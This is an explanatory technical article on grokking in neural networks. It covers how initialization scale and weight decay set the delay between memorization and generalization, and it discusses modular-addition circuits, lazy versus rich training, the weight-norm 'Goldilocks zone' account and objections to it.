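# How initialization scale and weight decay select between memorization and generalization in grokking

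## Delayed generalization and the two settings that control it

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but does badly on unseen examples until, after a long stretch of further training, it begins to get those right as well. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking* after seeing it in small networks trained on tables of arithmetic. Normally, performance on training data and performance on unseen data improve more or less together, and a common rule of thumb is to stop training once performance on unseen data stops improving. Applying that rule to a grokking network would end training before the network generalized.

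The length of the wait, usually called the grokking delay, depends heavily on the size of the network's initial random weights and the strength of weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero. A researcher chooses both before training starts.

### The modular addition task

Much of the research uses a single toy problem, adding whole numbers modulo a prime number p. Sums wrap around at p, as hours do on a clock, so with p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. The numbers run from 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Researchers train the network on a random sample of these pairs, often 30% (about 3,830), and test it on the rest.

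The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Power and colleagues compared the task to filling in a Sudoku. Memorizing the training cells doesn't help with the empty ones, where a guess is right once in 113 tries, but a network that has learned the rule gets every cell right. Accuracy on the empty cells is therefore close to all or nothing, which is part of why grokking looks so stark here.

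Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with roughly 400,000 weights on a dozen operations, mostly with p = 97. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half barely changed until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The test loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

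That run used no weight decay because the team wanted to show how late generalization can begin. In a separate comparison on another task, composing permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the training data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. A pull towards the *initial* weights also helped, though less than a pull towards zero. So a preference for small weights probably explains only part of the benefit, which is also how the team interpreted the result.

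The amount of training data also affects the delay, and its effect is easy to confuse with those of initialization scale and weight decay. On the permutation task, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and test curves move together and there is no delay. Comparisons of initialization scales or weight decay values therefore mean little unless the training set stays the same size.

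### Initialization scale and weight decay

Write θ for the full list of a network's weights. The weight norm is the length of that list treated as a vector:

‖θ‖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² + …)

Software libraries draw a network's starting weights at random with a standard spread. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) multiplied all of these weights by the same factor, α, called the initialization scale. Setting α = 1 keeps the library's default, and α = 2 doubles the starting weight norm. Changing α usually affects the output more than the norm, because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output. In a simple three-layer network without bias terms, α = 2 makes the output eight times as large.

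Weight decay comes in two forms. Training lowers a loss L(θ), a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples, by repeatedly moving the weights a little way down the loss's slope ∇L(θ). The learning rate η sets the size of the move. The first form of weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. The slope of the penalty is λθ, so a step becomes

θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

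As the right-hand side shows, the penalty makes each step multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ before applying the ordinary gradient update. The second form, decoupled weight decay, omits the penalty and multiplies the weights directly.

For plain gradient descent the two forms are the same thing. They differ for Adam, the optimizer in most grokking experiments, which divides each weight's move by the typical size of that weight's past slopes. If the penalty sits inside the loss, its slope goes through the same division, and weights with a history of large slopes shrink less than they should. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed this out and proposed the variant AdamW, which keeps the shrinking outside the division:

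θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ is a running average of the slopes of the loss, v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In their paper, the shrinking factor is 1 − λ. The widely used PyTorch implementation, *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, multiplies λ by the learning rate, which gives the 1 − ηλ above.

In grokking, it matters whether weight decay is added to the loss as a penalty or applied separately, as in AdamW. Once a network has fitted its training set, the gradient of the training loss is nearly zero, and what remains comes mostly from the penalty. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam then divides its gradient, λθ, by that gradient's own typical size, so λ largely cancels and the weights shrink at a rate that hardly depends on it. With AdamW, the rate is proportional to λ, so a value of λ from an experiment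 with one form does not carry over to the other.

The grokking literature uses very strong weight decay by ordinary standards. Power and colleagues' other experiments mostly used AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each step. Without gradients from the loss, the weights would halve about every 690 steps. With PyTorch's default of λ = 0.01 and the same learning rate, halving would take about 69,000 steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as a typical value for training language models.

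### A stored table or a rotation

A network can get the training cells right in at least two ways. It can store the answers one by one, or it can compute the sum. The parts of the network that store answers are the memorizing circuit, and the parts that compute the sum are the generalizing circuit. Both can be present at once, each adding its contribution to the output.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the generalizing circuit computes in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on 30% of the p = 113 table with AdamW, η = 0.001 and λ = 1. It had fitted the training pairs early on and generalized after around 10,000 passes through the training set. (Each pass was a single step, since they used all the training pairs at once.) The circuit turns addition into rotation:

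1. The first layer converts a into the two numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. This places each input at an angle on a circle. The frequency w is a multiple of 2π/113, so the circle closes after 113 steps just as the arithmetic does.
2. The middle layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using the school identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. The two angles have now been added.
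3. For every candidate answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This has its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The last step sums over frequencies because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the best wrong one. With one frequency w, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores about 0.998. The best wrong answer differs between frequencies, so the right answer's total is well above the others.

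The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies. The evidence that it works this way is strong by the standards of the field. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers deleted everything in the output except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry those frequencies, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

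The memorizing circuit is much less well understood. Nanda and colleagues expected a stored table to be spread thinly over all frequencies and based a measurement on that expectation, but they did not analyze the table's internal structure. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, represent memorization in a toy model as a literal lookup table, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

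Nanda and colleagues tracked the two circuits separately by deleting either the five frequencies or everything except them at each point in training. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorized and did not use the frequencies of its eventual solution. From there to step 9,400, the trigonometric circuit grew and took over the training pairs, while the test loss stayed flat. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the remains of the memorized solution disappeared, the weight norm dropped sharply, and the test loss finally fell. The jump in test accuracy therefore comes thousands of steps after the generalizing circuit starts to form. The researchers credit weight decay with driving this process, and their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. Power and colleagues' division run grokked without any, but it had a million steps, compared with 40,000 in Nanda and colleagues'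 standard run.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that later work named the rotation algorithm the "Clock". It also reports earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism on the same addition task.

### Lazy and rich training

Circuits describe what a trained network computes. A second set of terms describes how the weights change during training, and it is directly relevant to the initialization scale.

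Let f(θ, x) be the network's output for input x, and θ₀ its starting weights. As long as the weights stay close to where they began, a straight-line approximation holds:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(θ₀, x) measures how sensitive the output for x is to each weight at the start of training. These sensitivities act as fixed features of the input, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes to the output. A network is in the lazy regime if it fits its data while the linear approximation stays accurate. It then behaves as a linear model on features set by the random initialization. In the rich regime, also known as feature learning, the weights move far enough that the features change to suit the task.

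The fixed features also define a measure of similarity between two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ₀, x) · ∇f(θ₀, x′)

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that corrects the output for x′ also changes the output for x a lot. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel does not change during training, which makes the network exactly lazy.

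*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that lazy training depends on scale and does not require infinite width. Large initial weights can make a finite network lazy, provided its starting output stays bounded. In one experiment, they generated data from a network with three neurons and trained a second, two-layer network to imitate it. The second network recovered the three neurons when its initial weights were small. When they were large, it fitted the training data just as well, but its weights moved only slightly and it never recovered the neurons. Performance on new data got worse as the initial weights grew, until it levelled off at the performance of the linear model.

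A lazy network can fit its training pairs in modular addition and still have very little basis for predicting the rest. The pairs (3, 5) and (4, 4) have the same sum, but they share no symbol, and random starting weights give no reason to treat them as more similar than (3, 5) and (4, 7). Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, conjecture that "memorization" in grokking experiments is just the early, lazy part of training, before the features start to change.

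### Notation

Papers on grokking use the same letters for different quantities. For example, α can be the initialization scale, the output scale (a fixed factor that multiplies the network's output), the strength of weight decay or the learning rate, depending on the paper.

| Quantity | Symbol here | Symbols elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization scale | α | λ in Chizat and colleagues |
| Output scale | s | α in Kumar and colleagues and in Chizat and colleagues |
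| Weight decay | λ | γ in Liu and colleagues, α in Varma and colleagues |
| Learning rate | η | γ in Nanda and colleagues and in PyTorch, α in Loshchilov and Hutter |

### Timing or outcome

Nobody disputes that initialization scale (α) and weight decay (λ) change the delay, but it is much less clear whether they do anything else. Every network with enough data may eventually reach the generalizing solution, with α and λ affecting only how long it takes, or they may also determine whether the network gets there and which solution it ends up with.

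The sources disagree on whether initialization scale and weight decay determine if a network generalizes or only when. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, a 2025 position paper, attributes grokking to poor initialization and argues that shrinking the initial weights removes the delay, which suggests that initialization affects timing. Liu and colleagues hold that generalizing solutions have a particular weight norm, so a network that starts well above it without any regularization never generalizes. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favours whichever circuit produces more output for a given weight norm. They predict that some decay is necessary but that its exact strength affects only the speed. Kumar and colleagues report grokking with no weight decay and a rising weight norm, which is hard to reconcile with either Liu's or Varma's account.

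*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay as a factor that "triggers or accelerates" the passage from lazy to rich training. If decay only accelerates the passage, longer training could replace it, but if decay triggers the passage, a network without it may stay in the lazy regime however long it trains. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the correlation between weight norm and grokking is widely observed but that the norm's causal role remains unclear.

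## The weight-norm account of grokking

The argument that weight norm causes the delay in grokking begins with *Omnigrok*. Liu and colleagues plotted a network's training loss and test loss against its weight norm, found that the two curves have different shapes, and attributed grokking to the mismatch. Using this explanation, they induced grokking on ordinary datasets and removed most of it from modular addition. They did not explain why the test curve has the shape it does, and much of the later dispute is about that.

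### The reduced loss

The loss depends on thousands of weights at once, so nobody can plot it directly. Liu and colleagues reduce it to a function of one number, the norm r. All weight vectors of length r lie on a sphere, and moving around the sphere changes the direction of the weights but not their overall size. On each sphere, they look for the point with the lowest training loss:

θ*(r) = the θ with ‖θ‖ = r that minimizes L_train(θ)

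The reduced training loss at r is L_train(θ*(r)), and the reduced test loss at r is L_test(θ*(r)). The test data does not affect θ*(r).

In practice, they approximate θ*(r) by training on the sphere. They multiply standard starting weights by α and rescale the weights to the resulting norm after every optimizer step. The final training and test losses give one point on each curve, and runs with other values of α give the rest.

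Training loss plotted against weight norm is shaped like an L. At a very small norm, the network's outputs are too small to match their targets, so the loss is high. Past a certain norm, some direction in weight space fits every training example, and the loss stays near zero. In a ReLU network, the loss can stay this low because each neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a layer by a positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor therefore changes the norm but not the network's function. Some factor gives any larger norm, so a network that can fit its data at one norm can also fit it at every larger norm.

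The test curve looks like a U. Its left arm has the same cause as the L's, since a network that cannot fit the training examples will not predict new ones either. On the right, training still finds weights that fit the training examples, but those weights do badly on new ones. The network does well on both in a band of norms between the two arms, which Liu and colleagues call the Goldilocks zone. They describe the U as common in experiments and do not claim to have proved it for every network and task.

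### How the landscape produces a delay

A network that starts with a large weight norm, above the zone, has a minimum of the training loss close by in almost every direction, so it fits its training set quickly and its norm changes little. It has then memorized the training set at a large norm. The gradient of the training loss is almost zero there, so without weight decay the weights barely move.

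With weight decay, the weight norm shrinks slowly while the training loss stays near zero, on the flat part of the L-shaped curve. The test loss, which is U-shaped in the norm, falls once the norm decreases toward the bottom of the U. The delay before this drop depends on the strength of the decay and on the initial norm.

A network whose initial weight norm is below the zone must grow its weights to fit the training data. As the norm rises into the zone, training and test loss fall together.

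*Omnigrok* presents as an intuition the idea that the weight norm falls after memorization while the training loss stays near zero. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) later proved that, with a vanishingly small learning rate and weight decay, training after memorization approximately minimizes the weight norm among the weights with zero training loss. The proof doesn't cover cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

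Liu and colleagues first tested this account in a teacher-student experiment, in which a student network learns from examples to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The student has 5 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 5 outputs, or about 11,000 weights. That is far more than it needs to memorize the training set, which has 100 examples with 5 target numbers each, or 500 in total.

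With α = 0.5, the student's training and test losses fell together. With α = 2 and no weight decay (λ = 0), the student fitted the training examples, but its test loss stayed high. At the same α, it generalized after a long delay with λ = 0.03 and after a much shorter delay with λ = 1.

These results match the loss landscape, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weight norm. Setting α = 2 also makes the student's initial outputs about eight times as large, and either change could have caused the delay.

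The landscape may also explain why the amount of data matters. With a larger training set, the training loss resembles the test loss more closely, so fewer weight settings give a low loss on one but not the other. One of the paper's authors wrote in a forum thread, *paper summary omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data*, that the gap between training and test performance at large α often appears only when the training set is reduced, and that they did not yet understand the mechanism.

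### Grokking on images, reviews and molecules

If starting with a weight norm above the zone causes grokking, then raising the initial weight norm should produce grokking on tasks where it had not been observed. Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on three such tasks.

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. A network trained on only 1,000 of them, with enlarged initial weights, fitted its training images early and improved on unseen digits much later. The same kind of network normally learns MNIST with no visible delay. Generalization was also delayed on IMDb, a set of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, with initialization scale α = 6 and weight decay λ = 1. The same happened on QM9, a database of small molecules whose chemical properties the network has to predict, with α = 3 and no weight decay. The effect on all three tasks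 was less dramatic than on arithmetic.

These runs are good evidence that initialization scale matters outside arithmetic. They are weaker evidence for the norm as the reason.

The QM9 run is hard for this account to explain because it used no weight decay. Either something else shrank the weight norm along the flat part of the L, such as a tendency of the optimizer itself towards smaller weights, or the network generalized by another route. Later work makes the second explanation more plausible. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction with no weight decay and a weight norm that rose throughout training.

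The choice of loss also matters more than it would if only the weight norm counted. The main MNIST experiments used squared error, the squared difference between the outputs and their targets, and initialization scales below ten were enough to produce grokking. With cross-entropy, Liu and colleagues needed α = 100, which multiplies the initial outputs of a three-layer network without biases by a million. The task and the starting norm at a given α are the same under both losses, so the position of the right arm must depend on how the loss changes with the size of the outputs.

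None of this implies that large language models grok. A commenter in the same thread noted that such models usually see their training data about once, whereas grokking experiments go through a small dataset thousands of times. The paper's author replied that they would be "pretty surprised" if the results on constraining the norm were very relevant to training large language models.

### Holding the norm constant

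Liu and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, on a transformer that learns modular addition and groks at standard initialization. They multiplied the initial weights by α = 0.8 and held the norm at its reduced value by the same rescaling after every step. The training and test curves then rose almost together.

A 20% reduction is small, so holding the norm fixed probably matters more than starting with a lower one. A freely trained network usually increases its norm while it memorizes, and weight decay then shrinks the norm. Holding the norm at 0.8 rules out the increase, so the network never reaches the region where memorizing is easy. The author in the thread wondered whether the constraint prevents memorizing circuits from forming, which would connect the landscape to the circuits described by Nanda and colleagues.

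A reader in the thread proposed a different explanation. Once a network gets every training example right, the easiest way to reduce its cross-entropy loss further is to make all the outputs larger, which makes the network more confident without changing any answer. With a fixed norm, the network can't do this and has to lower its loss by improving its features. This is a reasonable account of why a constraint helps. But as another reader replied, it would apply to a norm fixed at any value, and Liu and colleagues claim that the value matters.

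In later experiments, reported in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held networks at a range of weight norms. The networks grokked at every norm, but took longer at higher ones. Networks therefore seem able to grok outside the zone, though they do so more slowly above it.

A similar constraint also works when built into the architecture. The transformers in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) normalize the vectors passed between layers, which bounds the size of the activations but does not constrain the weights. These models skipped the long memorization phase with or without weight decay.

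### Why arithmetic groks without enlarged weights

Image classifiers need enlarged initial weights to grok, but transformers trained on modular addition grok at the standard initialization scale (α = 1). Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the representation, the numbers the network uses to encode its inputs.

In MNIST, the input itself contains useful information. Two images of a 7 share many dark pixels, so a network that fits one will tend to get the other right. In modular addition, the symbols carry no such information, and each number starts out as a random vector. The network can still fit the training pairs from random vectors, but the later layers have to fit each pair more or less individually, which takes large weights. If the vectors lie in a useful arrangement, such as the circle of the rotation algorithm, one simple computation covers all pairs and smaller weights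 are enough.

A good representation therefore fits the data at a smaller norm than a bad one. This puts a network with standard initial weights in an odd position on arithmetic tasks:

1. The starting norm is large enough to fit the training pairs with random, unhelpful vectors, so the network memorizes them quickly.
2. The starting norm is above the one at which a good representation would generalize, so the network begins to the right of the zone even at α = 1.
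3. Weight decay lowers the norm until the bad representation can no longer fit the training pairs so easily. Improving the representation then becomes the way to keep the training loss low.

On images, the second condition mostly fails. The raw pixels are already a decent representation, standard initial weights are inside the zone, and only a large α pushes the network out of it. Liu and colleagues attribute the more dramatic grokking on arithmetic to the need to learn a representation from scratch.

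The third step does not fit the measured timing very well. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the trigonometric circuit began to grow thousands of training steps before the sharp drop in weight norm that is supposed to make it necessary. A threshold at a particular norm could not explain both the early growth and the later drop, but a steady pressure towards smaller weights could, because weight decay was acting throughout training.

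The mismatch between the training and test losses also depends on which pairs are in the training set. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking without singling out the norm. In its account, grokking requires that the region of weights with low training loss only partly overlaps the region with low test loss, and that training enters the overlap late. On this view, learning rate and weight decay determine when a network reaches the overlap, and the data and architecture determine where the overlap is.

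To test this, Tian and colleagues trained the same transformer with the same settings on half of the addition table modulo 97, but changed how they split the table. Addition is symmetric, so (3, 5) and (5, 3) have the same answer, and they always kept such pairs on the same side of the split. Test accuracy stayed low across ten random seeds. Grokking gradually returned as they separated more pairs, until only about 70% stayed together. In an ordinary random split, about half of the pairs stay together.

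The result shows that counting training examples can mislead, but "never groks" may be too strong. If (a, b) and (b, a) count as one fact, a random half of the table covers about 75% of the facts, while the symmetric split covers only 50%. Nanda and colleagues' network generalized from a random 30% of the table, which covers 51% of the facts, with p = 113 and strong weight decay. The symmetric split might also generalize with a different training recipe or more time.

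### Two meanings of "Goldilocks zone"

The name comes from *The Goldilocks zone* (2018), an earlier study of initialization that was not about grokking. Fort and Scherlis measured the curvature of the loss around random starting points at different distances from zero. They used the ratio Tr(H)/‖H‖, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This is the total curvature divided by a measure of the Hessian's overall size. When the ratio is large, the loss curves upwards in nearly every random direction. They found high values only in a thick shell around zero, and the weight norms produced by standard initialization methods fall inside that shell.

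Fort and Scherlis's zone is thus a property of starting points. They took the ratio as a sign that a point is a good place to start optimizing, though it did not correlate with the network's accuracy at that point.

They do have one result that resembles the U. They trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, while confining the weights to random low-dimensional spheres of a fixed radius. Validation accuracy was good only when the radius was close to that of the standard initialization, and it fell on both sides. When they instead confined the weights to flat planes, which extend outwards from the starting point, small starting norms did as well as the standard one. On a plane, unlike on a sphere, the network could move out to a larger norm. These results are consistent with Liu and colleagues' picture, although a random low-dimensional slice restricts the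 weights much more tightly than *Omnigrok* does.

The weight norm does not define Fort and Scherlis's Goldilocks zone either. Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, studied homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^L, where L is the number of layers. If one enlarges the weights by α and divides the outputs by α^L before computing the loss, the loss stays the same. Its gradient with respect to the weights is 1/α as large, so a learning rate α² times as large makes every step α times as long. The enlarged network then follows the original's path scaled up by α, with the same relative curvature at each corresponding point.

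A starting point of any norm can therefore be inside the curvature zone if the outputs are scaled to match. Vysogorets and colleagues also found that being inside the zone only imperfectly predicted successful training. In one convolutional network, slightly increasing the initial norm made learning break down even though the starting point was still well within the zone.

The same argument extends to weight decay under plain gradient descent. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so multiplying the learning rate η by α² and dividing λ by α² leaves the shrinkage per step unchanged. Two networks with very different norms would then memorize at the same step and grok at the same step. In a homogeneous network, the norm therefore matters only relative to the output scale, the learning rate and the decay.

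### The homogeneity objection

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, turned homogeneity into a direct objection to the weight-norm account. A classifier's answer is the class with the largest output. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies all the outputs by c^L, so the largest stays the largest and every answer stays the same:

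f(cθ, x) = c^L f(θ, x)

Any classifier that exists at one norm therefore exists at every other norm. If a network at the bottom of the U generalizes perfectly, doubling its weights moves it far up the right arm without changing how well it generalizes. Since generalizing solutions exist there too, the poor results on the right must come from which solutions training finds. Lyu and colleagues note that neither Fort and Scherlis nor Liu and colleagues explain much about why a narrow zone should exist.

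At weight norms above the L's corner, many weight directions have a training loss of almost zero. The reduced loss is defined by minimizing the training loss, which does not determine which of these directions is used. The reduced test loss therefore depends on which one the optimizer reaches, and another training method could produce a different U from the same network.

Output size alone can also produce part of a U-shaped test loss. Suppose a three-layer network sorts inputs into ten classes with a cross-entropy loss. On one training example, the right class leads the other nine by 1, and the loss is 1.46. On one test example, a wrong class leads the other nine by 1, and the loss is 2.46. Doubling all the weights raises both leads to 8. The training loss falls to 0.003 and the test loss rises to 8.0, though the network's answers stay the same. Because this effect doesn't change test accuracy,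 plots of accuracy against norm are better evidence for a zone than plots of loss.

When readers in the thread raised this point in a slightly different form, the author conceded the basic point and replied that the claim should be about how densely generalizing solutions occur in different regions of weight space, not whether they exist there.

In a homogeneous network, each weight direction gives the same classifier at every norm. If a "solution" means weights with high training accuracy, the share of solutions that generalize therefore doesn't depend on the norm. It can depend on the norm if a solution means weights with low training *loss*. With two classes, for example, getting the cross-entropy loss on an example below 0.01 requires the correct class's logit to exceed the other's by about 4.6. Doubling the norm of a three-layer network makes this gap eight times as large, so directions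 that had only an eighth of the required gap now reach that loss. At a small norm, only directions that separate the classes by a wide margin reach a low loss, while at a large norm nearly any direction that classifies the training examples correctly does. If wide margins go with generalization on a task, low-loss solutions are more likely to generalize at a small norm.

The filter works differently under squared error, because the network must fit fixed targets on the training examples whatever its weight norm. If the weights are large, its units' outputs must nearly cancel on those examples. They need not cancel on new inputs, so predictions there can be far too large.

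In both versions, the weight norm acts through the size of the outputs, and an experiment on modular addition supports this for cross-entropy. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) held the norm fixed, changed only the number dividing the outputs, and reproduced most of the delay that a larger norm adds. Under squared error, the norm's effect was about half as large as under cross-entropy, and dividing the outputs could not account for it.

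Lyu and colleagues accept that initialization scale and weight decay control the delay. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, using plain gradient descent and a weight decay of 0.0001. It fitted the training pairs within a million steps and generalized after about ten million. They then raised the initialization scale α from 1 towards 100, setting the last layer's weights to zero so that the starting output was zero at every α. Generalization came later as α grew, and weaker weight decay also delayed it. Because the network is homogeneous in all its weights, it can represent the same classifiers at every one of these weight norms, so the extra delay must come from the path that training takes.

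## Why large initial weights keep a network from learning features

Lyu and colleagues' result implies that the extra delay comes from the path of training, which depends on the initialization scale. Large weights need only a small relative change to move the output by a given amount, so a network that starts with them can fit its training set before its features have changed much. A network that starts with small weights must change them much more, relative to their size. A model with two weights shows this exactly.

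### Two weights and a target of 1

Let the weights be u and v, the output f = u² − v² and the target 1. Both weights start at α, so the output starts at 0. The loss is ½(f − 1)², and there is no weight decay. If the training steps are very small, the weights follow these equations:

du/dt = 2u(1 − f)

dv/dt = −2v(1 − f)

The weight u grows at the same relative rate at which v shrinks, so their product stays at its starting value, uv = α². Training ends when u² − v² = 1. Substituting v = α²/u gives the final weight:

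u² = (1 + √(1 + 4α⁴)) / 2

| | α = 10 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final u | 10.025 | 1.00005 |
| Final v | 9.975 | 0.010 |
| Kernel at the start | 800 | 0.08 |
| Kernel at the end | 800.01 | 4.0 |
| Time to get halfway to the target | 0.0009 | 1.1 |

During training, u changes by 0.25% with α = 10 and grows tenfold with α = 0.1. The kernel in the table is the NTK. For this model it is a single number, 4(u² + v²), the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the two weights. It rises by about one part in 80,000 with α = 10 and fiftyfold with α = 0.1. Both models fit the target, but only the one with α = 0.1 changed its features substantially.

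The kernel also sets the speed of training, because df/dt equals the kernel times (1 − f). At the same learning rate, the model with large weights therefore gets halfway to the target more than a thousand times sooner. This matches grokking experiments in which networks with enlarged weights fit the training data quickly.

Laziness alone doesn't produce the late improvement. Once f reaches 1, both derivatives are zero and the weights stop changing. Laziness explains why a network might generalize badly, but it has to be ended by weight decay or by training error that the lazy network cannot quite remove.

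### Which solution training finds

One target is too little to show generalization. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyzed the same model with one pair of weights for every input coordinate:

f(x) = Σ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ = Σ βᵢ xᵢ

This is an ordinary linear model with coefficients βᵢ, written in an unusual way. If there are fewer training examples than coefficients, many choices of β fit the data perfectly. Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the choice that minimizes

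Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For large α, the ratios βᵢ/α² are small and q(z) is about z²/4, so training finds the β with the smallest sum of squares, which is the lazy solution. For small α, q(z) grows roughly like |z| log|z|, and training comes close to the β with the smallest sum of absolute values. That solution tends to have many zero coefficients, which helps when only a few inputs matter.

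Suppose the true rule is "the answer is the first number", and the only training example is x = (1, 0.5) with answer 1. The correct coefficients are (1, 0), but (0.8, 0.4) fits the example equally well. The theorem gives these results:

| α | β₁ | β₂ | Prediction for the new input (0, 1), true answer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
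| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The difference arises because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its size. The first input is twice as large as the second, so the first pair of weights is always pushed twice as hard. When α is large, training ends almost immediately, and the coefficients end up in the same 2:1 ratio as the inputs. When α = 0.1, training takes longer and the growth compounds. u₁ grows almost tenfold and u₂ about threefold, and squaring these weights widens the gap further.

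On larger problems, the two solutions need different amounts of data to generalize. If only r of d coordinates matter, the small-α solution needs on the order of r log d examples. The lazy solution needs on the order of d, although it fits a smaller training set just as well.

Reaching the good solution can require extremely small initial weights. If the second input in the example were 0.9 instead of 0.5, α would have to fall to about 0.00001 before β₂ dropped below 0.1. Woodworth and colleagues found that a moderately large α is enough to come very close to the lazy solution, but that coming close to the other extreme can require an exponentially small α. Analogous models with three or more layers don't need α to be nearly as small. Very small initial weights also slow training, because the gradient approaches zero as the weights do.

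They therefore recommend the largest α that still generalizes. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, the standard initialization was right at the edge of the lazy regime. If standard initialization is already that close to the lazy regime, it is less surprising that Liu and colleagues could delay generalization on MNIST with initialization scales below ten.

### Scale relative to the target

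Whether weights are "large" depends on what the network has to output. Chizat and colleagues derived a criterion by comparing two changes during a training step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the network's sensitivities to its weights. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the sensitivities change. For squared error, that is guaranteed when the following number is far below 1:

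κ = (distance from the initial output to the target) × ‖second derivative‖ / ‖first derivative‖²

Both derivatives are taken with respect to the weights at the start of training. In the two-weight model, the distance is 1, the second derivative has size 2, and the squared first derivative is 8α². So κ = 1/(4α²), which is 0.0025 for α = 10 and 25 for α = 0.1. The value for α = 10 equals the fraction by which u moved, 0.25%.

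Multiplying the network's output by a fixed factor s multiplies both derivatives by s. Because κ has a squared derivative in its denominator, it falls as 1/s. In a homogeneous network with L layers, multiplying the initial weights by α has the same effect as an output scale of α^L. Both statements require an initial output near zero. Otherwise the distance to the target grows with s and cancels the decrease in κ. Experimenters usually keep the initial output near zero by subtracting it, or by pairing units that cancel each other, as u and v do.

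Chizat and colleagues also proved that, over any fixed training time, the weights move by an amount on the order of 1/s and stay within about 1/s² of the linearized model's path. For losses such as squared error, if the network has enough weights to fit any labels, similar bounds hold however long training continues, so a sufficiently lazy network of this kind never starts to learn features without something such as weight decay. This guarantee does not cover cross-entropy, which Kumar and colleagues note eventually drives nonlinear networks away from their linear approximation.

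Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the paper that attributes grokking to poor initialization, put the same idea into one ratio. Their toy network multiplies a single input by (1/Z) Σ aᵢbᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of two layers and Z is a constant. The target is the input times S. They compare the initial size of the weights with the target:

weight-to-target ratio = Σ₀/S, with Σ₀ = Σ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²) / (2Z)

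A large ratio Σ₀/S makes the network lazy. The two-weight model is a special case with Σ₀ = 2α², so for S = 1 the ratio is 200 when α = 10 and 0.02 when α = 0.1. Its kernel grows during training by a factor of √(1 + (S/Σ₀)²), which depends on the initial weights and the target only through this ratio.

A researcher can therefore make a network less lazy by shrinking the initial weights, the output or the inputs, or by enlarging the targets. Width also affects how lazy the network is. In a very wide network with the usual scaling, many units contribute to fitting the target, so each one needs to change only slightly.

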